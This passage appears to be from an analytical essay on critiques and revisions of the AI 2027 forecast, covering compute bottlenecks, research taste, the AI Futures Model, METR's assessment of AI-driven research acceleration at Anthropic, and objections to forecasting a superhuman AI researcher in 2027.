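titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* stops at the superhuman coder. Steve Newman, who expects advanced AI substantially later than the AI 2027 team does, took on the rest in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, published the same month as the scenario. Amdahl's law holds that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI cannot help at all with 1% of the work, the work can go at most 100 times faster, however quickly AI does the other 99%. Newman pointed out that AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and doubted that AI would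 speed up all of it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered in the supplement that research is not a fixed set of tasks, so an AI that chose experiments three times as valuable would triple the pace of progress even if each experiment took as long as before. Newman replied that better choices cannot compensate for every slow activity, and that choosing well is an advanced skill that AI will probably develop late.

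Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued more simply in the comments that an SAR, by definition, does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster. Even the 1% of the work that AI had found hardest would then go 30 times faster, which would raise the limit on the overall speedup from 100 times to 3,000 times. Newman agreed that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

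The hard-to-automate work instead delays the SAR. Newman accepted Greenblatt's suggestion that their real disagreement was about the time from SC to SAR and the SC's multiplier. For that stretch, the forecast relies only on the guesses about missing skills and the list that gave 5.8. Greenblatt thought the published multipliers were too high and the human-only years somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

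### Whether labour can replace computing power

Greenblatt considered computing power the more serious limit. A billion fast copies of the best mathematicians could transform pure mathematics, which needs no experiments, but AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and adding researchers does not increase the supply of chips.

Economists ask whether labour can substitute for computing power, so that enough thought makes up for missing experiments. If the two are complements instead, adding labour alone eventually achieves nothing, like adding cooks to a kitchen with one stove. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to determine which is true from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and they estimated how much the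 companies changed their mix of the two in response.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on whether researchers need raw computation or experiments close in size to the leading models. When they counted raw computation, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that labour and computation are substitutes. When they counted experiments close in size to the leading models, which needed more computation as the models grew, the estimate was about zero, meaning that labour cannot replace experiments at all. In that case, they showed, software alone produces an explosion only if better algorithms make the next improvement easier to find. But then human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

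The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no figures for most companies' research computation, so they applied one reported ratio, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. They warned that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40% amounts to a middle position. They assume that each tenfold cut in computing power reduces the speed of progress by the same proportion. If labour and experiments were strict complements, each further cut would reduce it by a larger proportion, until a faster workforce no longer sped up progress. Survey answers about a single tenfold cut are not enough to distinguish these cases.

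Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI expected the limit to take effect early. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the argument, doubling research effort yields about one doubling of output or less once the need for experiments and data is included. If the yield starts higher, it soon falls, and a software explosion ends before algorithms become ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett also thought that automating AI research would require such broad abilities that AI might automate ordinary work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have strong incentives to automate their own research and plenty of data to do so.

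Kokotajlo and Lifland's main answer to the computing limit is research taste. Lifland argued on AXRP that a company with unlimited coding would still be short of experiments, but that an AI with five times better taste would get five times as much from each one. As evidence that taste varies a lot, they cite the very high pay of top researchers and the 3.25 figure from their survey. They see no sign that ability levels off near the top of the human range, and suggest by analogy that the best possible human might be about ten times better than today's best. They call this highly speculative. The survey supports the idea that better choices save computation, but it consists of eight people's guesses about differences between colleagues, and the SIAR and ASI would be far more capable than any of those colleagues.

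Time is a separate constraint. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. AI 2027 doesn't need infinite growth, but its last gap fits 95 years of human research into 58 days. Every experiment and training run on the critical path must fit within those 58 days, so a three-month run would break the schedule. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly answer this by saying that companies in the story mostly continue training existing models instead of training new ones from scratch.

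### Whether AI progress would sustain itself

A research lead may matter less than whether each improvement in AI produces a larger one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no added people or chips. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using speedups reported by engineers, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, and they did not rule out that it would cross the threshold soon.

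Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used Cunningham and colleagues' model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the gain per point would have to be only two-thirds larger. Such different estimates from the same model are a good reason not to rely on either figure.

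*TasteVal* (2026) adds the effect of better taste, which makes each experiment more productive. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on this effect more than any other, and Cunningham and colleagues left it for later work. When taste is included and AI does all the research, even a modest return to researcher quality makes progress self-sustaining. The result does not apply while people still do part of the work.

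Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, expects people to keep doing part of AI research. In September 2026 Narayanan argued that AI can take over any task someone can specify, but that people remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. In software engineering, Narayanan's example, many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. This is evidence against a large speedup from automating coding alone. It is weaker evidence about a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which by definition could also do the work between tasks.

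Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, so the field will learn less even as each person produces more. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert similarly expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland did include a penalty for lost diversity, ranging from 5% to about three-quarters of research speed, but they called that range a wild guess.

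Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still doubts the software explosion but has moved closer to Kokotajlo on timing. In 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level AI was about three decades away. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AIs using a fixed pool of chips would set off a huge acceleration within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that even the lower figure called for serious preparation.

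METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had put a similar question to a wider group in an August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general questions. Fitting six years of growth into two is a threefold speedup. If half of progress comes from software, that requires a progress multiplier of 5, the value AI 2027 assigns to the SC when it first arrives.

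The participants then imagined AIs outperforming people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts gave a threefold acceleration a better-than-even chance only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Even then, some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The medians are not robust, because there were 18 participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

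## How the forecast was revised and how it compares with events

In December 2025, the AI 2027 team merged its timelines and takeoff models into one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old timelines model had. Newspapers reported this as a retreat from 2027, which the authors disputed in January 2026.

Lifland's own view changed less than the model's output. He had distrusted the old model's early date and kept his median for the superhuman coder (SC) at 2030. His new median for full coding automation was mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the date the new model produced from his estimates. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, which produced a date of late 2029 from Kokotajlo's estimates.

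### The AI Futures Model

The new model replaces the SC with the Automated Coder (AC). A company has an AC when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This standard is somewhat easier to meet than the SC's.

The model's first stage predicts when an AC will arrive. It extends METR's time horizon trend to the task length each forecaster thinks an AC would need to handle, then adjusts for AI's help with research, slower growth in chips and staff, and the possibility that doublings of the time horizon get easier.

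The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Faster coding soon leaves the company short of computing power for experiments, so the pace depends mostly on research taste. An AC that already has good taste, or whose taste improves quickly, shortens this stage.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. The model keeps the old milestones and adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without more chips, progress accelerates only if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the old takeoff model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only taste improved. Doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, a growing supply of chips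 can still move AI towards superintelligence, but more slowly.

With Lifland's median estimates and superexponential growth, the old model put the SC in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
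| Software progress needs experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this came from AIs' 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Most of the rest came from better modelling. For example, the old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as discoveries got harder. The bug titotal had noticed also contributed. The largest correction was therefore to the estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding, an effect nobody had measured well.

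### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's predictions with events. They gave each metric a pace, where 1 means as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65% of the story's.

The scenario's takeoff takes place during 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

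Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, a gain of less than a fifth of the predicted rise. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the AI 2027 website. The average also depends on the method used, and is 75% when taken over individual predictions instead of categories.

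Steve Newman objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, not what AI could do in the real world. The authors estimated that AI's boost to research speed was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. This objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on that boost.

The authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, which answers part of Newman's complaint, but it is weak evidence about the speed of research. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the shortfall in research speed mainly to a lower estimate of its level in early 2025. Their estimate of the progress multiplier for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

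By August, they put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of what the scenario had forecast. They thought the early 2026 chapter, about coding automation, had held up well, and the mid-2026 chapter less so, because China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority.

### Coding uplift

By then, the authors had begun moving their forecasts to earlier dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

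The August revision changed the method more than the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways of predicting when an AC would arrive, based on company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work because of AI). They gave uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift would amount to full automation.

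An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of their method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an AC would mean an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC would arrive in May 2028.

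Other plausible inputs give very different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The 1.04 is the low end of the estimate in a METR study, which probably understated the benefit because developers who relied on AI were reluctant to take part and work without it. The 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. In its results, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo's figure of five months was more cautious than this trend.

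Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors conceded that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They also made the takeoff somewhat slower by including the time needed to retrain a model with a new algorithm. After these changes, Kokotajlo's median for the SAR was the end of 2028.

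### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence overturned that forecast. METR had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

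The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

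Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased internal models are included.

Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and that attribution matters most for AI 2027.

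### What a doubling implies

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the figure at 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the authors' model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

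This is a speedup of overall progress, not of software alone. With AI 2027's even split between algorithms and computation, an overall speedup of *s* requires a multiplier of 2*s* − 1. Here is what that means for the range METR considered plausible, if AI's share is 80% throughout:

| Overall speedup | Part due to AI | Software multiplier | When the story reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
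| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Around the end of 2026 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | About March 2027 |

On this conversion, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic only a month or two ahead of the story, while Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. Different baselines may explain part of the gap. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, when easier discoveries were still available, while AI 2027's multiplier compares progress with and without AI from the same starting point. People working without AI would now progress more slowly than they used to, so the multiplier should be somewhat above 2.5. METR's uncertainty is larger than the disputed lead, since a speedup of 1.3 would leave Anthropic many months behind the story.

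Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that such a speedup, a doubling of overall progress, requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Sustaining the faster pace takes a larger gain, perhaps tenfold, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

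Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The tenfold figure depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which is disputed.

### Back to 2027

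On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for these forecasts. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the pause the authors urged would not prove the forecasts wrong.

They used several methods to estimate the date of the SAR:

| Method | Date |
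|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

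The first three rows assume no further acceleration from automation, so the case for 2027 requires the recent pace to last but not a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. The rows are not independent of one another, because several use Anthropic's own data. Self-reports may also be too high.

The last method gives the earliest date but is hard to trust, because it keeps only a small, extreme set of simulations from a model that had just failed. If those simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moves later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly in them.

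Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why the model had failed, but they thought the likeliest causes included how it treated AIs close to the AC milestone. They had revised this part of the forecast most in December 2025, when they lowered their estimate of how much AI would help before full automation. That revision fixed real errors, but if METR is right, the new estimate was too low. An underestimate would also reverse the pattern in the scenario's grades, in which AI's effect on research had lagged far behind the other metrics.

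### Objections to the new forecast

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change and thought much of it was overdue, since AI companies had been describing a similar acceleration for months. But Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

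Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later grew doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause of the acceleration, but that computing power for experiments is still a likely driver. If Anthropic's researchers had many more chips for testing ideas, AI's share of the acceleration could be well below 80%. At a share of 40%, a doubling would imply only a 1.3-fold speedup from AI. METR's reasons for its higher figure might answer this objection, but they are not public.

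Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect slow progress often think that AI will struggle to acquire skills outside AI research, where data is harder to collect. METR's assessment isn't evidence about that, so people who held this view before November have no new reason to give it up.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) challenges the SAR forecast more directly, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that the original scenario's 80% time horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark results are 33 and 41 times as long as the two companies' horizons, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either projection.

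Lifland had expected such a large gap, and in 2025 he set the SC's threshold 20 times as high on METR's tasks as on real work. Naam's comparison with benchmarks suggests that even this allowance was too small. Slow growth on real work would be a bigger problem for the forecast than a fixed gap. But a short horizon does not rule out a large speedup today, because researchers can divide long projects into pieces that AI can finish. A short horizon is a stronger objection to expecting an SAR within a year, since an SAR would have to carry out the whole project without human researchers.
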